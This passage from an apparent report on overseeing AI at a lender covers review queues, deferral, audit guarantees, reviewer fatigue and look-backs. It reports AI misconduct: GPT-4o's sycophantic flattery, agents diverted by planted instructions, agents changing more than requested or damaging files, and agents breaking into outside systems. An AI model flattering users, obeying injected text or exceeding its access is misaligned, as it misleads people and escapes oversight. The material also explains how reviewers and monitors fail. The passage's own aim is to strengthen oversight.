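If reviews take seven minutes on average, events in a queue with one reviewer wait an average of 28 minutes at 80% load and over two hours at 95%. Splitting ten reviewers into ten specialist queues would therefore lengthen every wait. It is better to let any reviewer take the first look and send only confirmed faults to specialists.

Customers also ask questions at night. If a third of the 559 flags arrive before the reviewers start at nine, ten people will need until about half past one to clear the backlog. In simulations calibrated to public data on Pix, Zeimarani and colleagues found that scheduling the same total hours to match the arrival of alerts cut the share that expired from 52% to 2%. They also found that a routing rule with fixed thresholds outperformed one that took account of the queue, but no longer did so when they halved the team.

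The cost rule also changes when the queue is full, because the real cost of a review is then the benefit of the review it displaces. After the second filter, 64% of flags are real faults, so each review prevents about $155 of harm on average, and displacing one costs far more than $5.

Sending more cases to people can let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who checks 125 actions proposed by a coding agent, most of them hard to judge. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then reliability falls by two percentage points with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%.

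| Reviews before fatigue starts | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything | Lowest share let through | Share of actions reviewed at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

Without fatigue, the lowest-penalty policy in Turan's setup was to send almost everything to the reviewer, because the penalty for letting a forbidden action through was 50 times that for a false alarm. Adding fatigue reversed this result, but the reversal depends on an assumed fatigue curve that Turan did not fit to real people. The reversal shows that it is unsafe to assume a fixed 60% chance of correction when the workload changes, but it cannot be used to choose a review rate.

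### Separate thresholds for review and suspension

With two thresholds, the lender can have a person examine a signal without suspending the system. Narayanan and Nagaraj use two for drift in an agent's written reasoning. When drift passes the lower threshold, a person reads a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. Software suspends the agent if drift passes 1.5 times that threshold, or if a lower-level flag stays open for more than 2, 5 or 14 days, depending on the agent's risk tier.

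For the riskiest agents, the lower threshold is set so that a sound agent crosses it in 5% of monitoring periods. With one period a day, a bank with 20 such agents would get about one false flag daily. Suspending an agent each time would be very disruptive, but a person can handle one extra review. If reviewers fall behind, however, sound agents are still suspended when the time limit runs out.

The simulation didn't test the human part of this design, because no agent fell into the range where a person would decide. All ten sound agents stayed below the lower threshold, and the seven drifted ones exceeded it by a factor of 3.3 to 8.3.

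The lender can set two daily fault thresholds for each of the assistant's topics. If reviewers usually confirm ten faults a day on late fees, the lender could alert the owner at 20 and switch the topic off at 50. By chance alone, the count would reach 20 about once in 290 days. Doubling is a poor trigger for a topic that averages one fault a day, because chance would produce two or more on about one day in four.

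### Systems that learn when to defer

In the methods above, people set the thresholds. In *learning to defer*, the system instead learns from past reviews which cases to hand to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a version that accounts for the review queue. For each answer, the system compares the expected harm from an error with the burden of a review plus the delay that one more case causes for the others.

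In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each case in the queue. If reviews were instant, the system should send an expert every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. When experts finish a case in only 35% of rounds, the formula puts the cut-off at 69% at most, and the cut-off falls further as the queue grows.

Estimating these chances is difficult because the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If answers at some confidence level are right 65% of the time, the first three reviewed will all be right in 27% of cases. A system that then assumes such answers are always right will stop sending them to experts, so it never gets the reviews that would correct its estimate. The researchers' algorithm instead assumes the lowest plausible accuracy given the reviews so far, and keeps sending answers to experts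 until it has enough evidence.

They tested it on two small Qwen models with two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions. The confidence signal was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. When all 20 samples agreed on a medical question, the answer was right only 79% of the time with the larger model and 68% with the smaller. On those questions, a system that treated the agreement score as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best learning version. On mathematics, where agreement was a better guide, that system was competitive with the basic version of the algorithm.

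The model assumes that experts are always right and that the mix of cases never changes. The lender can't count on either, so it should keep sending a small random share of confident answers to reviewers and retrain after every model update.

### Methods that guarantee an error rate

Some methods promise that, with a stated confidence, the error rate among automated decisions stays below a limit. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, applies one to payments. A fraud score and two thresholds divide them into those the system approves, those an analyst reviews and those the system blocks. The system may approve or block on its own only if random audits support it:

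1. Fix the scoring model and a list of possible thresholds.
2. Audit a random share of payments and wait until the true outcomes are known.
3. For each threshold, calculate an upper limit for the error rate.
4. Add an allowance for how much the rate may have risen since the audited payments.
5. Automate only where the total is within the permitted rate, and leave the rest to analysts.

In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited payments were fraudulent. The upper limit on the fraud rate, with no allowance for change, was 1.906%, just below the permitted 2%. The system then approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments itself. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so people handled 24% of all payments. Of the payments the system approved, 1.48% later proved fraudulent.

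The guarantee holds only if every audited payment in a category had the same chance of selection, the analyst chose the audit period without looking at the errors, and the confidence level accounts for every threshold and date tested. The allowance for change must also be large enough, which current data can't confirm. Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Nobody knows the outcomes of today's approved payments yet, so the same audit record is consistent with all of them being sound or all of them being fraudulent.

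A wrong guess for the allowance can lead the method to permit unsafe automation or block safe automation. In a stress test where the true error rate was above the limit, the method wrongly permitted automation in up to 4% of runs with the right allowance, 61% with half that allowance and nearly 100% with none. An allowance 50% too large almost eliminated these mistakes but cut the chance of permitting safe automation from 29.5% to 1.2%.

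On three public datasets with simulated audits and no allowance for change, the method automated 67% to 84% of decisions, while people handled 24% to 46% of cases, including audits. On online payments, people handled 27% of cases with a 5% audit rate, 23% with 10% and 38% with 30%, so more auditing reduced their workload only up to a point. A simpler method that set its thresholds once needed fewer reviews on two of the three datasets, so keeping the evidence current can require more reviews. On card payments, people handled 46% of cases on average, but they had to review every case on the worst 5% of occasions.

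For the lender, suppose the goal is 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of unflagged answers are faulty, with an allowance of 0.1 percentage points. If the reviewers find no faults, the number of random checks needed is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.004)} \approx 748$$

The earlier audit, which found two faults in 2,000 answers and put an upper limit of 0.36% on the fault rate, also meets this goal. Either result is valid for a single test, but repeating the test every week requires a stricter confidence level.

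The same calculation can guarantee that a model agrees with human reviewers at a stated rate, if each disagreement counts as an error. But the result depends on which reviewers the lender chooses. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A promise of 95% agreement would mean little until the lender decided which attitude it wants its reviewers to have.

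### How routing breaks down

The simplest failure is an alert that nobody owns. A detector's messages go to a shared mailbox, and everyone assumes someone else reads them. The lender should name an owner and a deputy for each detector before switching it on, and count unassigned events at the end of each day.

A manager with a long queue may also raise the detector's threshold. If the scores of sound and faulty answers follow bell curves of equal width, raising it until the false positive rate drops from 2% to 0.5% has this effect:

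| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 2,390 | 810 |
| Precision | 17% | 39% |
| Recall | 80% | 63% |
| Missed faults a day | 100 | 187 |

The queue is shorter and precision has doubled, so the dashboard looks better, but nearly twice as many faults go undetected. The second filter leaves fewer flags (559) and misses only 140 faults. Any threshold change should require a new audit sample, then approval from someone who isn't responsible for the queue.

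A single fault can fill the review queue. If a bad update causes 5,000 flags in an afternoon, ten reviewers would need seven working days to read them one by one, and flags from unrelated faults would wait behind them. Software should group flags that share a document, a topic and a software version into one event. A reviewer then reads a random sample from the group, because some of the flags may have a different cause. If one flag in ten does, a sample of 20 will include none of those flags 12% of the time.

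Reviewers facing a deadline may be tempted to close events without reading them. At the lender, 64% of filtered flags are real, so the chance that ten in a row are all false alarms is only about 1 in 30,000. If a reviewer reports such a run, or closes a burst of events just before the deadline, that is a reason to reread the cases. The lender should also use the label "expired" for events that nobody reached, because a reviewer who is behind has an incentive to choose "closed on time" if the only other option is "late".

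## Making human review work

The lender calculated its staffing on the assumption that a reviewer who opens a faulty case has a 60% chance of correcting it in time, but nobody had measured this. If the true figure is much lower, the lender is paying ten people for very little protection.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence comes from a test of human approval that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment where Claude Code asked permission before it acted. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

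They refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

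On these figures, having a person check everything the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the decline. Part of it may also reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since those who click through quickly get there soonest and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

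Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in their work and habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the pipeline flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate there falls even if auto mode is no safer.

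The experiment has limits too. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the post announcing it as the new default. The testers' own projects were not at stake, and developers protecting their own databases might read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands were refused in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In its earlier tests, 0.4% of real calls were wrongly blocked. The commands in the experiment also looked dangerous as text, and approval systems that judge only text did badly in tests where the harm was hidden in a project file. These limits probably can't account for a gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% figure doesn't apply to every kind of review.

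### What a low catch rate does to the cost rule

With $400 of harm and a $5 review, the earlier rule made a review worthwhile if at least 2.1% of cases were faulty. Replacing the assumed 60% with the testers' rate gives

$$p > \frac{5}{400 \times 0.136} \approx 9.2\%$$

This is generous, because it assumes that the lender corrects every fault a reviewer catches in time. About 17% of the assistant's flagged answers are faulty, so they would still be worth reading. At the 5% rate after 50 prompts, the threshold rises to 25%, and they would no longer be worth reading.

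The effect on customers is larger than the effect on the budget. A detector with 80% recall and reviewers who catch 60% of the faulty answers it flags would correct 48% of all faulty answers. If the reviewers catch 13.6%, they would correct 11%. Comparing an answer with a document is a different task from approving a command, so the lender has to measure its own rate.

### Automation bias in medicine and lending

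*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews research on people before testing language models for the same bias, distinguishes two errors people make: following wrong advice and overlooking problems the system didn't flag.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists made the first error. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their answers.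 The table shows how often people got the case right, or refused the command, when the machine's output was wrong or dangerous.

| Reviewers | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 14% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 20% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 46% |
| Physicians whose own first answer was right | 65% |
| The same physicians, when a source seemed to support the wrong answer | 35% |
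| The same physicians, when no source seemed to support it | 92% |

When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. The physicians' figures look better partly because they exclude cases where the physician was also wrong at first. The last two rows are based on only 23 and 25 decisions, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source gave support. Even so, the gap between the two rows is large enough to take seriously.

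Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the AI helped them. But oversight depends on whether the person improves on the AI. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 87% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, so the physicians using the AI probably did no better than the AI would have done alone.

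*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a randomized trial with 70 clinicians. Those who worked with an AI scored 82% to 85% on diagnostic cases, compared with 75% for clinicians' own first answers. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the abstract), which was not significantly different from the teams' scores.

Behaviour may be less extreme in ordinary work. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who received a chatbot's assessment from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

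*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence closest to the lender's scoring model. In the study, 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some worked alone, some with an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned that relying on the biased one could lead them to discriminate.

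The warning made no difference, as participants followed both systems equally. They didn't follow either closely, choosing an applicant the AI had graded two points higher only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Even so, staff using the discriminatory AI favoured men, while staff working alone slightly favoured women. A weak influence on each decision was enough to change the result for a whole group, and no reviewer would notice this from her own twelve choices. The lender therefore still needs to compare approval rates, even if staff review every refusal.

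### What to put before a person

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Attention explains at most part of this gap, because most single commands are harmless, while almost any plan contains something a user would do differently, and rejecting a plan often just means asking for a better version.

Still, the gap fits developers' own reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. These users stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky command as a reason. People seem to be better at noticing that an agent is doing the wrong thing than at vetting the commands it runs.

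The lender's agent should therefore present one proposal, such as "close card 4417 and send the $212 balance to the new account ending in 88", instead of asking for approval of seven tool calls one at a time. Software then has to block any call or amount that isn't in the proposal, because otherwise the agent could use that approval to take actions the reviewer never saw.

The proposal should also state the consequences of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 105 the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports fall into both groups). For a payee change, the reviewer should see the old and new accounts, the amount about to be paid, the date the customer's phone number last changed,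 and a warning that the bank can't recall the money.

The number of questions a reviewer gets also matters. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed over a million reminders that software sent to 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and their acceptance of new reminders didn't fall over the following months. This suggests that crowding and repetition within a case are more of a problem than long exposure. However, the study is observational, and clinicians were right to ignore some of the reminders.

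*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital that averaged 48 alerts per admission. Later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital cut the number of alerts by 75%, and staff accepted more of the remaining alerts.

When permission prompts become a nuisance, people switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind as expecting attacks designed to exhaust reviewers or to feed them harmless-looking summaries. The lender should set a daily limit for each reviewer and leave payee changes blocked once all reviewers have reached it. It should also treat a sudden run of routine requests just before a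 payee change as suspicious.

### Independent judgement and the power to refuse

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer is the best-known remedy for automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which it reduced over-reliance. The medical experiments are less encouraging. The physicians in Chanda's experiment all answered first, and many still gave up correct answers when a source appeared to support the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, and clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better on final diagnoses and next steps. But the AI in that trial was usually right, and because deciding first protects against wrong answers, a test with few of them will tend to understate its value.

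This suggests that the lender's staff should record a decision from the file before seeing the score in cases where the model is least reliable, such as applications just below the cut-off. Once repayments are known, the lender would count how often seeing the score changed a decision for better or worse. The lender should also withhold the reviewer's view from the model, because Everett and colleagues saw signs that the clinician's answer influenced the AI's when it was provided, despite instructions to analyse the case independently.

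*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. A document name beside an answer mostly makes the reviewer more confident. A highlighted sentence in the full document lets the reviewer see both the 60-day postponement and the next line, which says that interest continues.

Reviewers also need to be able to reject the AI's proposals. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants and found that these people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification, or if managers count closed cases, most reviewers will approve. The lender should require the same explanation for approving and rejecting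 a proposal, let reviewers amend it instead, and require any manager who overrules a reviewer's rejection to sign for that decision.

### Testing the reviewers

Approval rates can't show whether review works. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that people dismiss medical alerts for good reasons as well as bad ones. To check its reviewers, the lender needs cases whose right answer it already knows.

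Anthropic's experiment was a *seeded test*, in which someone plants a known fault among real cases. Airports do the same with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the lender gives each of its ten reviewers one planted fault a day, it spends 70 minutes of review time and has 50 results after a week. If reviewers catch 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 74%. After four weeks at the same rate, the interval narrows to 53% to 67%. A single reviewer has only 20 results by then, and 12 catches would give an interval of 36% to 81%, so the lender can use these results to judge the review process but not individual reviewers.

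The planted cases should include some sound answers, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. They should vary in difficulty and appear both early and late in a shift. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted but not which ones. Software must keep the planted cases from affecting real accounts and exclude them from the fault statistics.

Planted faults include only the kinds someone thought of. *Double review* covers real cases, by giving a random sample to a second reviewer who can't see the first verdict. Suppose the first finds 80 faults, the second finds 75, and 60 are the same. The first reviewer caught 60 of the second's 75, or 80%, which suggests about 100 faults in total:

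$$\text{total faults} \approx \frac{80 \times 75}{60} = 100$$

Together they found 95, leaving about five that both missed. The formula assumes that the two reviewers miss faults independently, but a well-hidden fault is likely to escape both, so the estimate can be too low. In Anthropic's data, if the testers and the classifier are treated as the two reviewers, the formula estimates 978 dangerous commands, 35 of them missed by both. The actual total was 1,053, and both missed 110. Double review is better for revealing disagreement about the rules than for estimating how many faults both reviewers miss.

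### Approvals that go stale

Even when a reviewer makes the right decision, the system can act on it wrongly. Suppose a lender's reviewer phones a customer on the number on file at 14:05 and approves her new payee account. At 14:20 the lender learns that a thief had changed that number the day before. The agent can still use the approval until it expires at 15:05.

Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, propose tying each approval to the facts behind it:

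1. When someone approves an action, software stores the facts, the version of the rules and the approver's authority that the decision relied on.
2. If any of these changes, the approval lapses, even if the old value later returns.
3. Immediately before acting, the system checks that the approval still stands, and lets no new event in between the check and the action.

Researchers reported in October 2026 that they had replayed 42 scripted cases through two versions of a control system. The cases contained 23 actions that should not have gone ahead given the final facts. Fifteen of these took effect in the version that checked approval only once, compared with one in the version that tied approval to the current state. That one took effect because the facts changed after the system had released the action.

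The researchers wrote the cases themselves and deliberately built the comparison system so that it could not check again. They acknowledge that rerunning the ordinary rules just before execution would have caught many of the same changes. Two of the four researchers also appear to work for a company that sells such controls. The replay shows that the design meets its specification, but it doesn't measure how often approvals go stale in practice.

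The safer version also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with five, and extra requests wear reviewers down. To avoid this, the system should cancel an approval only when a fact it relied on changes. In five further cases with many irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change in the file made 74 unnecessary checks, while the selective version made none. But if someone forgets to list a fact, the approval stays valid when it shouldn't. For payee changes, the lender should list the phone number, the address, the password, any fraud report and the new account.

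### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
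- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

For most remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply to the lender's scoring model from December 2027.

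Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list. Gaudeul's participants ignored an explicit warning. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. Heavier use of agents might explain both the knowledge and the lax review, but the link persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

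The Act also leaves it unclear how anyone would prove a failure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that showing undue influence requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and there may be no agreed answer on questions of fairness. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Results from seeded tests would give experts evidence to cite, at least for errors of fact.

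### Should the law require human review?

Critics of a legal requirement for human review point to evidence that reviewers often miss faults. If reviewers can't do the job, requiring them makes a bad system look safe without improving it. A lender could defend a discriminatory model by saying that staff reviewed every refusal, then blame an employee when a refusal proves unlawful. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), summarizing the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, warns that oversight alone may even perpetuate discrimination. On this view, the law should address whether a system is fit for use before it addresses who oversees it.

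Supporters of human review value it for more than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to non-discrimination. A refused applicant can ask a person for reasons and offer facts the form had no room for. In its case study of lending, the German research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. Someone also needs the authority to switch a system off, and the experiments on approval prompts are not evidence against that.

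The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the evidence against review mostly concerns people who approve a stream of individual outputs. That evidence is a good reason not to count such approval as a safeguard until someone has measured how well it works, but it does little to justify abolishing appeals or removing the person who can stop the system. The lender could let the classifier decide routine calls and have people review payee changes, borderline refusals and appeals. It could then assume that reviewers catch errors only at the rate its seeded tests support.

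## Containing the harm, correcting it and telling those affected

When a reviewer confirms a fault, the lender has to stop further harm, correct the harm already done and tell the people affected. It can usually stop a fault in more than one way. Switching off the assistant would have ended the wrong answers about postponed payments at once, but also left 100,000 questions a day unanswered.

### Containment steps and their cost

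The table lists possible steps for each event, from least to most disruptive. The staffing figures assume that an application takes 20 minutes, a customer's question takes five, and a person works 140 hours a month.

| Event | Step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Staff decide the new website's borderline applications (say 1,400 a month) | 3 to 4 people |
| | Fall back to an earlier scoring model | Some accuracy |
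| | Stop accepting applications from that website | 7,000 applications a month |
| | Staff decide all applications | About 48 people |
| Bias | Staff review refusals just below the cut-off, in every group (say 2,000 a month) | 5 people |
| | Fall back to a model without the suspect input | Some accuracy |
| | Pause all automatic refusals and let approvals continue | About 20 people, or a growing backlog |
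| False answers | Replace one known answer with a referral to staff | Almost nothing, but reworded versions may get through |
| | Switch off the topic | About 85 questions a day, or one person |
| | Return to the software version before the faulty update | The update's other improvements |
| | Switch off the assistant | About 1,200 people, or no answers |
| Forbidden tool call | Stop the session | One customer has to start again |
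| | Take away the tool | Every request that needs it waits for staff |
| | Revoke all the agent's credentials | All refunds and account changes wait |
| | Undo what the agent changed | Staff time, and a risk of new errors |

Going back to an earlier model helps only if the newer one introduced the fault, for example through a bad retraining. It wouldn't help with the young applicants from the price-comparison website, because they would be just as unlike the data last year's model was trained on. The old model also has to still run. Engineers may have changed its data feeds since it was replaced, so the lender should test it on a day's applications every few months.

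Pausing automatic refusals works only for a limited time. The model refuses about 8,600 applications a month, so after three weeks without extra staff, about 6,000 applicants are waiting. Nine days later, the first of them reach the 30-day limit for a decision. Staff who take over should record their own decision before they see the model's score.

Restoring an old version or restarting an agent can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Staff should save the faulty model, its prompt and the logs before changing anything, unless this would delay containing ongoing harm.

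### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

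OpenAI had several signals before the release:

- Its automated evaluations looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
- No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update based on the first two signals and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because many people like it. OpenAI believes that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem, so the trial partly rewarded the behavior it should have detected. The lender's assistant could likewise get excellent ratings for promising everyone an interest-free 60-day postponement.

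OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking a release over a behaviour problem even when the measurements look good. It also planned to evaluate models for sycophancy, add a testing phase with volunteers, and give more weight to testers' impressions. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include any measure of how well the new process works. But the order of its response is a good model, because OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, which took effect within hours and reduced the harm while engineers carried out the slower rollback.

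### What an agent has done and cannot take back

Restoring an old model stops new errors but doesn't undo changes an agent has already made. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) define a *write* as an operation that changes something outside the agent. They call a write irreversible if the agent has no operation that restores the earlier state using only the information available at that moment. Under this definition, reversibility depends partly on preparation. For example, a change of address is reversible if the system kept the old address.

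| The agent's action | Can the lender undo it? |
|---|---|
| Raising a credit limit | Yes, until the customer spends the extra credit |
| Changing an address | Yes, if the system kept the old one and no post has gone out |
| Changing a payee account | Yes, until a payment leaves |
| Deleting a record | Only from a backup |
| Paying money into an outside account | Rarely |
| Emailing a statement to a stranger | No |

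El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish three situations after an agent leaves its task. If the agent only read data and the cause was a one-off slip, software can delete the steps after the last sound one from the agent's memory and let it continue from there. If the agent only read data but the cause is still there, it also needs a warning when it restarts. For example, it would otherwise reread the staff note that suggested a higher credit limit with no warning about it. If the agent wrote anything, their system passes the case to a person.

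The researchers tested the first two situations on 40 simulated tasks. Without recovery, an agent diverted by a planted instruction completed none of its goals. With a small recovery model, it completed 27.5%, compared with 35.3% when nothing had diverted it. A weaker agent recovered much less when the cause persisted (7.5% against 20%), because it often failed to use the warning. The system relied on another detector to identify the step where the trouble began. The researchers didn't test the system on writes, so the results don't show that software can safely undo them.

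The rule also treats reading as harmless, which it isn't if the agent reads another customer's account. For the lender, a stricter procedure makes sense:

1. Stop the session and list every read and write since the first wrong step, using the payment and database logs, not the agent's own report.
2. If the agent wrote nothing and read only permitted data, remove the cause and restart it from the last sound step.
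3. If it made changes that the lender can still reverse, have a member of staff approve the reversals, and undo the latest change first.
4. Escalate everything else, including any read of data outside the agent's permissions.

Each reversal of an agent's change needs a check that the record still holds the value the agent wrote. For example, if the agent enters a wrong address on Monday and the customer corrects it on Tuesday, software that restores Sunday's address on Wednesday will erase the customer's correction.

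### Dating the start of a scoring fault

A *look-back* is a review of the decisions a system made while a fault was active. Suppose an update to a lender's data feed on 2 June leaves the length of credit history blank for some applicants, and the scoring model treats a blank as zero. A detector raises an event on 14 June. At 20,000 applications a month, the lender made about 8,000 decisions in those 12 days and has to re-score all of them.

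Three kinds of evidence can help show when the fault began, which the detection date doesn't reveal. The quickest to check is the record of changes, which lists the update of 2 June. This record can mislead, because another change may have caused the fault and an update may reach some servers days before others.

A cumulative sum chart gives a statistical estimate of when a fault began, which is probably just after the running total last stood at zero. In the earlier example, the chart raised an alert on day 8 and the total last stood at zero on day 1, so the best estimate of the onset is day 2. With so few days of data, that estimate could easily be wrong by several days.

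The strongest evidence comes from rerunning stored applications through the repaired system. An engineer starts at the detection date and works backwards, comparing old and new scores for 200 applications from each day. She should stop only after three days in a row without a difference. If the fault affected only 1% of applications while the update was spreading, a sample of 200 would miss it 13% of the time on a single day, but only about once in 400 times on three days in a row. El Hamraoui and colleagues' software applies a similar rule within a single agent session, going back through the steps and stopping only after several sound ones in a row.

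The lender can re-score every application since the last date it knows the system was sound, because computing time is cheap. Most of the cost comes from contacting people.

### Correcting 8,000 decisions

Suppose re-scoring gives this result:

| | Repaired model approves | Repaired model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model approved | 4,080 | 80 | 4,160 |
| Faulty model refused | 480 | 3,360 | 3,840 |
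| Total | 4,560 | 3,440 | 8,000 |

The lender should first help the 480 people it wrongly refused, because some are borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. It should offer them the loan on the terms they would have received in June, ask them only to confirm that their circumstances haven't changed, and avoid a second credit enquiry that could lower their scores with other lenders. Anyone who has already taken a more expensive loan has a fair claim to the difference in cost.

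Some of the 4,080 people correctly approved for a loan may have paid too high a rate, since a short credit history raises the rate as well as the chance of refusal. Anyone overcharged needs a lower rate and a refund. Many of the 3,360 people correctly refused may have received the wrong explanation. An applicant whose letter cited a short credit history she doesn't have needs a corrected letter, or she may spend a year trying to fix the wrong problem.

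The 80 people with loans they shouldn't have received did nothing wrong. Withdrawing the credit or worsening its terms would be a new adverse action against them. It is fairer for the lender to bear the risk and offer help early if a borrower misses a payment.

The lender should re-score applications using the facts and credit rules that applied on the day each was made, with only the fault removed. Otherwise, a stricter rule introduced on 10 June would make some wrongful refusals look correct. The lender also has to trace where else the faulty scores were used, for instance in decisions about credit limits.

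The look-back for bias has to work differently, because nobody can identify which 600 group B applicants missed out on loans in May. If engineers trace part of the gap to postcodes and remove that input, the lender can re-score the month's refusals and offer loans to everyone who now passes. The re-scoring covers all 8,600 refusals because limiting it to group B would itself be disparate treatment.

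A look-back can be far larger for an AI developer than for the lender, whose 8,000 records would take up 160 megabytes at 20 kilobytes each. After its agents broke into outside systems, OpenAI used about 7,000 processors and spent over $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Three incidents in 2026

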